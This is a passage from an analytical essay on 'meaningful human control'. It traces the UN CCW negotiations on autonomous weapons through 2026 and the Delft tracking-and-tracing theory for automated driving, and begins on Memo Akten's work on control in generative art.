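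L4 has a related weakness. The 2019 version would have allowed it for any exclusively defensive weapon, while the 2021 version restricts it to defence against objects. In a footnote to the 2019 version, Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that a sudden attack may require a faster response than a human can manage. They suggest special rules for such cases, and displays that use colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. A better display may help an operator who has several seconds, but not one who has a fraction of a second. If the desert gun has to fire that quickly, its operator can still decide when to switch it on and which part of the sky it may fire into, but has no time to veto each shot.

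## The United Nations text on human control, 2024 to 2026

Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted states to decide together how much control each use of a weapon requires. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, first in informal meetings and later in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group stated in its 2018 report that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which repeats this point and adds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under another, "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent should depend on factors that include the operational context.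 The principles therefore allowed the human role to vary with the setting, but they did not prohibit any weapon for giving people too small a role.

In 2023 the members gave the group its first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on.

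### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

By November 2024 the rolling text contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch, the 8 November version described human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of autonomous weapons. This wording treats some control as necessary but does not specify how much.

Under the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), such judgement and control is "needed" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. States "should" ensure it through five measures, among others:

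- They keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- They make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- They prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
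- They make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.
- They confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The aircraft that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours and strikes any tank it detects could satisfy this list. Its commander has limited the type of target, the area and the time, and the crew can call it back. If the commander also caps the number of strikes and can foresee their effects, the aircraft seems to meet nearly every requirement. But a search of 4,000 square kilometres over sixty hours could also satisfy the list, because the draft sets no figure for any of the limits. To object to the larger search, a critic would have to show that the commander could no longer foresee the effects over so large an area.

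One of the prohibitions in the December text comes close to setting a minimum of control. States may not use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. This rules out a weapon whose users have no idea what it will hit. However, the minimum applies only to control over effects, which a commander might achieve by choosing an empty stretch of sea and then taking no further part. The draft does not separately prohibit weapons that leave people too little to decide.

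In the December text, the phrase appeared in the section with the prohibitions, as a condition for using a weapon lawfully, and in the section on a weapon's life cycle, as something states should ensure throughout. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that In den Bosch presented changes to the text in January 2026. By July the requirement had its own paragraph shortly after the prohibitions, with four measures under it, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Duties to test weapons and make them predictable came later in the text, under the life cycle. The placement affects who has to exercise control. Designers could do much of what a life-cycle duty requires before a war begins, whereas a duty about use applies to the people who plan and carry out attacks.

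### A minimum that nobody has to name

"Context-appropriate" allows a minimum that varies with the setting, *m*(*s*), as Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules do for the gun at a desert base and the loitering munition over a town. But their rules specify a level for each weapon, while the adjective implies only that some level is right. Suppose one government lets the munition hunt for radars over the town under a supervisor with a veto, and another insists that a person choose every target. Both can endorse "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and call their own practice appropriate. States can therefore agree that there is a minimum without specifying it, which is useful in a body where any member can block a decision.

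Canada made the idea more definite in the GGE's final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript, Canada's delegate said that human judgement determines how much control is required and whether it should be direct or indirect. People could exercise that control before or during an attack. On this reading, the commander works out *m*(*s*) each time. Somebody has to do this because no treaty could list every situation in advance, but it means that the person whose control is in question also decides how much is enough.

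The United States objected on different grounds. In 2025 it said that the phrase was new, that IHL did not require it and that states interpreted it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", and wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and measures that help armies meet them. The United States was right that the phrase allowed conflicting interpretations, but so does its own formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

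### Why the word order changed

In den Bosch proposed "control and human judgement" for the final week. "Human" naturally applies to both nouns in the earlier phrase but clearly applies only to judgement in the new one, so an automatic mechanism could arguably count as control.

Britain welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need. The delegate said the important thing is human judgement about the law, which measures of control then put into effect. For example, an officer might judge that an aircraft must stay away from a village, and software might provide some of the control by enforcing a boundary around it.

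Israel also supported the new wording. It thought the old phrase encouraged people to expect continuous human control over a weapon while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate it. By contrast, Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

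The order of the words matters less if that clarification remains. After the report's adoption, Italy's delegate said that the report recognises human judgement and control exercised "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But "indirectly" could cover a designer who finished work years before an attack. Bangladesh had warned that the expression should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

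Merely pressing the "fire" button would not satisfy a requirement for judgement, so the new formula could be stricter than the old British promise of "human control". It would still allow someone to make the judgement long before the strike.

Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The reply is convincing for air defence but not for an aircraft that searches for tanks for six hours, because its crew has plenty of time to intervene. A text that really varied its requirements with the context could have treated the two cases differently.

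### Required safeguards or a list of options

States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC told the meeting that they were a "minimum baseline" and that all of them were necessary, though their details would vary. It acknowledged that they "don't prescribe specific thresholds", such as a maximum area or length of time. Some required only that a user "can" do something, so an army would have to be able to limit a mission's duration, for instance, but might not have to do so.

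As the ICRC reads it, the text sets a minimum list of safeguards but no minimum level for most of them. Canada rejected even a minimum list, saying that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that expressions such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional.

The ICRC wanted two firmer rules. In its working paper, it repeated its call to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they could be used without a significant risk of violations, such as attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but may be carrying only civilians again by the time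 the weapon strikes.

These rules would be easier to apply than a measure of human control. An inspector could check whether a weapon's target profile represents a person without establishing how well the operator understood the situation. The rules would also prohibit some uses that a particular commander might be able to control. The ICRC's case for them depends on how often control would fail in practice.

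### What remained in the final report

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September with one paragraph removed. Under that paragraph in the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that already existed. Austria regretted the removal, saying the paragraph covered manufacturing and other issues.

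The group had not finished by the afternoon of Friday 4 September, so in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" and meet again that evening, according to the United Nations transcript. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The key phrase in the adopted report is "control and human judgement". When in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he described this as a requirement meant to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. He added that the report specifies how people exercise both and contains measures to support them. The American delegate praised the paragraphs for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary for complying with IHL. A year earlier the United States had denied that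 the law required the combined concept, but it can accept the version in the report.

Austria said in the same session that a few delegations had brought many last-minute changes, some fundamental, and that the resulting text had lost important paragraphs. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France said it also lacked limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, among other things. Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the Friday afternoon, so negotiators probably removed or weakened it that night.

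Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. It reports that the final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and international law other than IHL, as well as predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four are close to the technical qualities that Roff and Moyes had put first among the elements of control. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation had suggested during the talks that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That standard would have depended on what the user needs to know and would not have required perfect prediction.

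| Text | Prohibition related to control | Measures | Required level of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | None | Factors for deciding the human role | Left open |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Five, which states "should" take | "Context-appropriate", with no figures |
| Draft report, July 2026 | The same | Four on judgement and control, with separate duties on testing and predictability | No specific thresholds |
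| Final report, September 2026 | Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law | Fewer details, with no reference to predictability or explainability | Enough for compliance with the law, with no stated amount |

The report's definition also affects which weapons need this control, because it covers systems according to what they can do, whatever their designers intended. Before the adoption, in den Bosch distinguished a specific group of targets identified by people, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system chooses. According to the United Nations transcript, a weapon that chooses within a category remains covered. The tank-hunting aircraft is therefore an autonomous weapon under the report, much as it is under Directive 3000.09, and its operators cannot avoid the requirement by saying a person chose "tanks".

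### Who would set the minimum

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Article 36 helped to found, wants the law to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that a key part of such control is the user's working understanding of the system. An operator who could stop a weapon but did not understand its behaviour would therefore not have meaningful control.

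The ICRC also still uses the older phrase. In the title of a November 2026 statement, it urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The GGE had settled on other words by then, and UNODA's programme lists a side event at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Austria wants a protocol that draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. It told the September meeting that many differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. In the same United Nations transcript, Russia called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with IHL but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods, which would permit the differences Austria warned about. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and argued that autonomous weapons have significant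 advantages.

Austria and Russia both accept that human control is required but disagree about who should decide what counts as enough. If each state decides, a government can lower its own standard when a weapon becomes useful, as the US Army did when it abandoned its early guidance on Patriot's automatic mode. Russia can reply that IHL still limits what a state may do, but that depends on what IHL already requires of the people who use these weapons, which governments also dispute.

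Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" does not create a legal standard beyond existing IHL or require constant direct control. It also noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duties on which Moyes based his argument for human legal judgement in each attack. Other states might argue that customary law binds Türkiye to the same rules, but according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye declined to treat the report's wording as evidence of that. If IHL sets the minimum and states have different obligations under IHL, the minimum may vary between armies as well as between settings.

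### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states, including 70 members of the CCW, wanted to begin negotiations. In October, 163 states voted in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The General Assembly had already reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

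The call that 163 states supported in the October vote was reportedly for "an instrument", so the vote does not show that all of them wanted a binding treaty with a minimum of human control. Fewer states explicitly wanted binding rules. Midway through the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 such states, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

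The CCW works by consensus, so even 98 states could not decide the matter. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with "develop". Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and the talks ended at about 4.45 on Saturday morning, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

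The conference gave the GGE two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The UN secretary-general had wanted such an instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

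The General Assembly can vote by majority, so willing states could pursue a stricter text there without waiting for Russia or the United States. Although South Africa wants a treaty, it warned the September meeting against moving the talks. India also favored the CCW, because its members include the major military powers. A stricter treaty without those powers might set a minimum but not cover many of the relevant weapons.

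A binding protocol that repeated "control and human judgement" could still leave each government to decide how much control is required. A political declaration could specify a maximum area or duration, but it would not oblige anyone to observe those limits. Switzerland told the United Nations meeting in September that it wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining legally and politically binding elements. Under that structure, the GGE could put the basic duty of human control in a protocol and more detailed limits in a declaration, or the other way round.

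## Automated driving and the measurement of control by degree

States at the UN agreed that people need control over autonomous weapons, but not on what that control consists of. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, had already proposed a theory of such control for automated systems in general, with self-driving cars as their main example outside the military. They argued that policymakers and engineers had a principle but no detailed theory from which to derive laws or design rules.

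The abstract of *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* brings the phrase from weapons to cars more directly than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did. It adopts the components that Horowitz and Scharre proposed for weapons, and reports a suggestion that drivers should have meaningful human control at all times, which puts the whole burden on the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from what makes a person responsible for an action and used that to work out who needs control.

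### Acting for reasons

They drew on Fischer and Ravizza, the philosophers whose conditions for responsibility Schwarz applied to weapons. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. First, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances the person would have recognised a strong reason to act differently and acted on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need across the street but cannot make himself go out to help fails this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this second condition, because he chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

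On this account, people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes. If responsibility instead required a human power to escape causation, a person who delegated a decision to a machine might automatically lose responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which a person acts, and apply both conditions to the person and the machine together.

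The first condition becomes **tracking**, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts about its environment. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, so that the person would not hold it if it were false. A car tracks the reason to protect a child if it brakes when a child is in the road and would also do so in other weather or on another street. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that correctly separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

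The second condition becomes **tracing**. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person at two moments to all the people who design and use a system. At least one of them must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them to account for it.

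The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each part of the condition has someone to meet it, but nobody meets both, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. (Meeting the conditions does not make a system's behaviour good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it.)

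### Why hands on the wheel are not enough

According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), the road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 define control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly. Under the Delft theory, this ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

In 2016 a driver died in a car in autonomous mode after the system mistook a large white lorry for sky. Another driver in such a car might have both hands on the wheel and be able to turn it at any moment. But if they do not know that the system can make this mistake, they have no reason to turn the wheel until the lorry is very close. The car fails to track the lorry, and the driver does not understand the car well enough to correct it. If the law blames the driver anyway, the driver becomes what the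 researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for something they could not control.

The problem is worst at the middle levels of automation. The standard scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the person drives or constantly supervises. At level 3, the car drives itself but the person must take over when prompted, and at levels 4 and 5 it does not rely on the person to do so. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues warn that partial automation could put drivers out of the loop. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that Heikoop's group compared the skills drivers have with the skills they need and found a critical gap around level 3. In a focus group, eleven Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that buyers understand these functions.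 The examiners did not want monitoring the system to be a key part of the driver's job.

People far from the car can share in meaningful human control because the theory does not require a system to track the driver's reasons. A car that will not exceed the speed limit when its owner is late for work tracks the legislature's reasons rather than the owner's. An engineer who knows where the sensors fail and accepts responsibility for those failures can meet the tracing condition without being in the car. A road authority can improve tracking without changing the car by building a separate lane without cyclists.

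A distant role does not automatically count as control, which could otherwise be too easy to claim. The legislators who set the speed limit cannot do anything about the white lorry, and Roff and Moyes insisted that control at one stage does not make up for its absence at another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a commander can keep control of a weapon without being involved at the moment of attack, but they doubt that following NATO's targeting procedure is enough. The commander must also be able to understand the weapon in practice and feel responsible for what it does. By the same test, an engineer who signs a safety form without understanding the car contributes nothing to its traceability.

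### Whose reasons a car should follow

The 2018 theory does not specify whose reasons are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) began to address this with a "proximity scale of reasons", which arranges reasons by how close they are to what the system is doing. On an ordinary journey, the closest reason might be the driver's intention to brake now. The plan to overtake a van and the wish to be home by six are more distant, and the manufacturer's aims, traffic law and the social norm against endangering cyclists are more distant still. Distant reasons tend to explain why a car follows a strategy, while close ones tend to explain how it carries the strategy out.

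The scale helps designers notice whose reasons they have left out. It does not measure how much control anyone has, and it does not rank reasons by importance, so when two conflict, someone still has to choose between them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think society should make that choice, and that nobody should standardise it once and for all.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a conflict in which an automated car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road where double yellow lines prohibit overtaking. After a few seconds, the human driver takes control and passes the cyclist. The framework represents the priorities of policymakers, vulnerable road users and passengers as mathematical functions, and uses them to score the paths the car could take.

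Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party scores each path from 0 to 1:

| Path | Policymaker | Cyclist | Passenger | Total, equal weights | Total, passenger counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Overtake | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The car should stay behind if the weights are equal and overtake if the passenger counts twice. Tracking is now a matter of degree, since one path can fit the human reasons better than another. But the result depends on the weights, which can't be found by measuring the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably have rejected overtaking whatever the totals, because they wanted automated cars to obey all traffic rules and only sometimes follow unwritten conventions. That makes the law a constraint on the car, whereas in the table it is one of three considerations.

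In an earlier simulation by Calvert and Mecacci (2020), a car gradually learned to overtake a cyclist while balancing safety against arriving on time. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say the simulation's equations covered only the variables needed for that case. Other influences, such as how society's values change the risks people accept, had to be described conceptually, without numbers.

### Scoring a driver who has to take over

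Researchers found it easier to put a number on tracing. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, broke automated driving down into components, mainly of the vehicle and the driver, so that an analyst can follow the chain of control from one to the next. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scored assessment from the same research group, the "evaluation cascade". An assessor gives each person involved a score on a six-point scale, with 5 as the maximum, for each of four aspects:

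- **A:** exerting operational control over the vehicle
- **B:** being involved as a human agent
- **C:** being able to understand and use the system
- **D:** being able to understand their moral responsibility for it

For each aspect, only the highest score that anyone achieved counts, because if one person performs perfectly, control may already be guaranteed. The final score is the lowest of these four scores, min(*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*). In the published example, a car that either a person or its software can drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. It was easy to establish that someone or something was operating the car, but much harder to find a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it.

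Now take a level 3 car on a motorway. Its driver is reading when the car approaches roadworks and gives seven seconds' notice to take over. The driver bought the car second-hand and has never learned which situations it cannot handle, but knows that the law will hold them responsible. An engineer at the manufacturer knows exactly how the car behaves at roadworks but regards any accident there as the driver's problem. An assessor might score them as follows (the scores are again invented):

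| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Best score | Score carried down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B. Involvement | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C. Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| D. Understanding of responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The final score is 3. It would have been 1 if the assessor had considered only the driver, because the driver understands the car poorly. Including the engineer raises the score, although the engineer will not help during those seven seconds.

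The 2018 paper describes the same situation with programmers and commanders. One person understands the system and another accepts responsibility, but nobody does both, so the tracing condition fails. The cascade does not detect this failure because it takes the best score for each aspect separately. To follow the theory, an assessor should first take the lower of each person's scores for C and D, which is 1 for both the driver and the engineer, and then take the highest of these results. The final score would be 1.

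The choice of rule also affects what a manufacturer has reason to improve. If a training course raises the driver's understanding from 1 to 4, the published score stays at 3, because the engineer had already supplied a 5, while the corrected score rises from 1 to 3. If the car instead gives thirty seconds' notice, and this raises the driver's first two scores to 4, the published score rises to 4 and the corrected score stays at 1. Adding another person to the table cannot lower the score under either rule, so the result also depends on how many people the assessor includes.

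### What the numbers mean

The cascade's scores are ordered judgements. A 4 means more understanding than a 2, but not twice as much, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the scoring subjective and the result qualitative, and they present the table as a compressed version for policymakers and engineers to refine.

Taking the highest and lowest scores is sensible for such judgements because it uses only their order, whereas an average would assume equal steps between scores. But the assessor still has to compare different aspects. In the motorway example, a 3 for involvement overrides a 5 for understanding, which makes sense only if 3 and 5 have the same meaning on both scales. The published account doesn't establish that they do, or that two assessors would give the same car the same scores. Until someone tests this,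 the cascade is better for showing which aspect of a particular car is weak than for ranking different manufacturers' cars.

Taking the weakest score as the final score still measures control by degree, since the result can be anything from the bottom of the scale to 5 and no score counts as a pass. The rule prevents strength in one aspect from compensating for weakness in another. If a regulator set a pass mark of 3, the car in the published example would pass on its average of 3.25 but fail on its final score of 2, because every aspect would need at least 3. The rule therefore makes a threshold stricter, but setting one is a separate decision from the scoring.

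The theory's treatment of this decision has changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven presented tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, and wrote that in practice it may be necessary to set "a reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system responds to the world. They expected this threshold to vary with the setting, so that a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. The 2022 paper, which Santoni de Sio co-wrote, stresses that exerting MHC is "not binary". It treats how much control would make someone a suitable bearer of responsibility as a question outside the theory, for further philosophical, cultural and social consideration.

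### Asking drivers how much control they have

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) sought more specific things to measure, and translated tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can aim for. The system should have an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it may operate. The people and the machine should have suitable and compatible representations of each other. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The machine's actions should be explicitly linked to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

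A driving simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) turned three of these properties into statements for drivers to rate. Participants steered under full manual control, shared control and traded control. In shared control, they felt the system's guidance through the steering wheel. In traded control, the driver and the system handed the steering over to each other. After the automated trials, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including that they had sufficient control, that the vehicle understood their intentions and that they felt responsible for the driving. They also rated their safety and trust.

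Such ratings are direct evidence of how responsible a driver feels, which matters for tracing, but weaker evidence of control. A driver who trusts a faulty car may feel fully in control until it fails, so it helps to compare the ratings with what drivers do. To rate the statement about "sufficient" control, drivers must also judge how much control is enough, so two drivers with the same control could give it a 9 and a 4. Participants had no accelerator or brake, which let the researchers isolate steering but makes the ratings hard to apply to an emergency in which the driver would brake.

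Feeling responsible may also conflict with feeling safe. Suryana's (2026) Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car that drives smoothly and rarely alarms anyone will weaken its driver's sense of responsibility. A designer could restore that sense by making the ride seem more dangerous, but it would be odd to prefer that car. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control for a related reason, pointing out that drunk driving would not be a problem for a self-driving car.

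### Calvert's principles and the missing minimum

The most general attempt to turn the theory into a method is by Simeon Calvert, a traffic engineer at Delft who had worked on the cascade. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, along with related ideas such as certification and value-sensitive design. From this he derived nine principles. Two are tracking and tracing. The others ask designers to:

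- distinguish people close to the machine's operation from those who influence it at a distance
- consider the whole system, including its subsystems
- use MHC both to design systems and to evaluate them
- keep improving the machine and the people who use it
- involve a wide range of stakeholders
- define the roles of person and machine clearly
- build in redundancy, so that a single failure does not lead to disaster

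His framework then places everyone who can influence the system at one of three distances from it:

| Distance | Who is there | How they influence the system |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | The machine, its user and sometimes a remote supervisor | Operating it and learning from experience |
| Further away | Designers, manufacturers and those who train users, along with the machine's surroundings | Design, software updates and training |
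| Furthest | Government, regulators and society | Laws, policy and public pressure |

In the motorway case, the framework would include people the scores leave out: whoever should have trained the driver, the regulator who should have asked whether seven seconds is enough, and a remote supervisor who might have been able to help. It would also show that the engineer influences the car through its design and updates, but not during the handover.

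Calvert begins by calling "a minimal level of control" vital for safety, so he accepts that some minimum exists, but he does not define it in either the principles or the framework. He writes of increasing the degree of MHC, and asks designers to consider the consequences of lacking it and how acceptable they are. He leaves the details to each field, where designers should define when a person must be able to intervene, and check their choices with regulators, practitioners and others affected. In his healthcare example, a doctor would have to approve an AI diagnosis before treatment, and the system would alert the doctor when its confidence was low. The approval requirement is clear, but the alert needs a figure for "low", which the framework does not include.

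The lack of a minimum matters most when a system changes after people have learned to use it. Calvert treats software updates and users' growing experience as two ways of improving control, but an update can make some of that experience outdated. Suppose an update enables a car to pass cyclists. The car may respond better to its passengers' reasons, but its driver, who has spent a year learning that it always stays behind cyclists, understands it less well. Calvert's framework gives the manufacturer a reason to offer new training. A required level of understanding would also oblige the manufacturer to withhold the update until drivers reached that level.

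## Memo Akten's continuum of control in generative art

In his doctoral thesis at Goldsmiths, University of London, *Deep Visual Instruments*, Akten (2021) applied the term "meaningful human control" from the weapons debate to generative art. Misunderstanding an image generator usually results in an unwanted picture, not the deaths that can result when drivers misunderstand an automated car. Akten works with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples. He complained that the networks then producing impressive images gave their users very little control, and he wanted to play one as a musician plays an instrument, hearing each note and adjusting the next.

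### Why he set no threshold

Akten cites Horowitz and Scharre as his source for the term "meaningful human control" (MHC). For weapons, he writes, it refers to a threshold of human control a system needs to be ethically, legally, operationally and diplomatically acceptable. He says that the details of this threshold do not carry over to his research, and that he feels no need to define another. He tries to maximise MHC, which he thinks of as "a continuum where we can have more or less (or no) Meaningful Human Control".

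Akten models this on creativity. Citing the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, he treats creativity as a continuum with several dimensions and doesn't look for a line between creative and uncreative work. For example, a song can have a bold melody and a routine rhythm, and there may be no answer to whether it is more creative than a song with a routine melody and a bold rhythm.

The comparison shows that a concept can be useful without a cut-off, but not that a cut-off is never needed. Little usually depends on whether a work counts as creative. When something does, as when a jury awards a prize for creativity, people draw a line somewhere on the continuum. Akten doesn't object to a threshold for weapons. He is interested in the amount of control, *c*, and doesn't need a required minimum, *m*, because he is designing instruments that nobody has to approve before an artist plays them.

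### The "generate" button and the faders

Akten quotes Roff and Moyes on the "fire" button and describes an artistic counterpart, in which a person presses "generate" and a stunning image appears. He says this accurately described the dominant way of working with these networks, which was to train one on some data and then take random samples from it. People could choose which images to keep, but he considers this an act of discrimination, and he wanted to give people more control over creation.

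Akten then replaces the button with a row of sliding faders. The faders might do nothing, set only the starting value of a random number generator, or change the image in a way the user cannot comprehend. Akten considers these cases equivalent for MHC. An engineer could easily tell a disconnected fader from a working one, but the user can't do anything deliberate with either. Affecting the output is therefore not enough for control in Akten's sense.

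### Why raw coordinates give little control

The incomprehensible faders are a fair description of how a generative network works. The network turns a short list of numbers, *z*, into an image, *y*. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 numbers, with one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. A network can produce it from a *z* of only 512 numbers because images of a given type have a lot in common. Nearly every face has two eyes in roughly the same place, so *z* doesn't have to specify them pixel by pixel.

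The set of all possible lists is the network's **latent space**. Each list is a point in this space, and nearby points usually produce similar images.

A user could attach a fader to each of the 512 numbers, but a single number typically doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a smile. Moving one fader might slightly change the chin, the lighting and the background at once. To widen only the smile, the user might have to move hundreds of faders by the right amounts.

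Researchers have found more useful directions through the space. In one experiment Akten describes, they took a network trained on faces, averaged the *z* of several faces with glasses, and subtracted the average for faces without them. When they added the difference to the *z* of a new face, the network produced that face wearing glasses. A fader that moved *z* in this direction would have an effect people could understand.

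However, such methods find only directions in which the training images vary. Akten imagines a designer who looks at a picture of a nebula, a glowing cloud in space, and wants smoother edges. If the training images don't include both smooth and rough nebulae, the method will almost certainly not find a direction for smoothness.

### Three conditions

Under the heading "Necessary and sufficient conditions", Akten lists three requirements:

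- **Intent:** The system can take in what the person wants and translate it into the output. People may start without a goal and form one as they explore.
- **Predictability:** The person can learn to foresee the results of their actions, although not necessarily at once or perfectly.
- **Accountability and expression:** The output results from the person's informed, conscious decisions, so they can answer for it, and it carries their personal style.

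The words "informed, conscious decisions" closely resemble Horowitz and Scharre's first component. But Akten treats accountability as something that follows once a system is predictable enough and has carried out the person's intent, not as a way to close a responsibility gap. His third condition therefore mainly adds the expression of a personal style, which has no obvious counterpart in the weapons debate.

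### Five systems

Akten built five systems to explore what such control could look like.

| System | What the person does | What the software does | Akten's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
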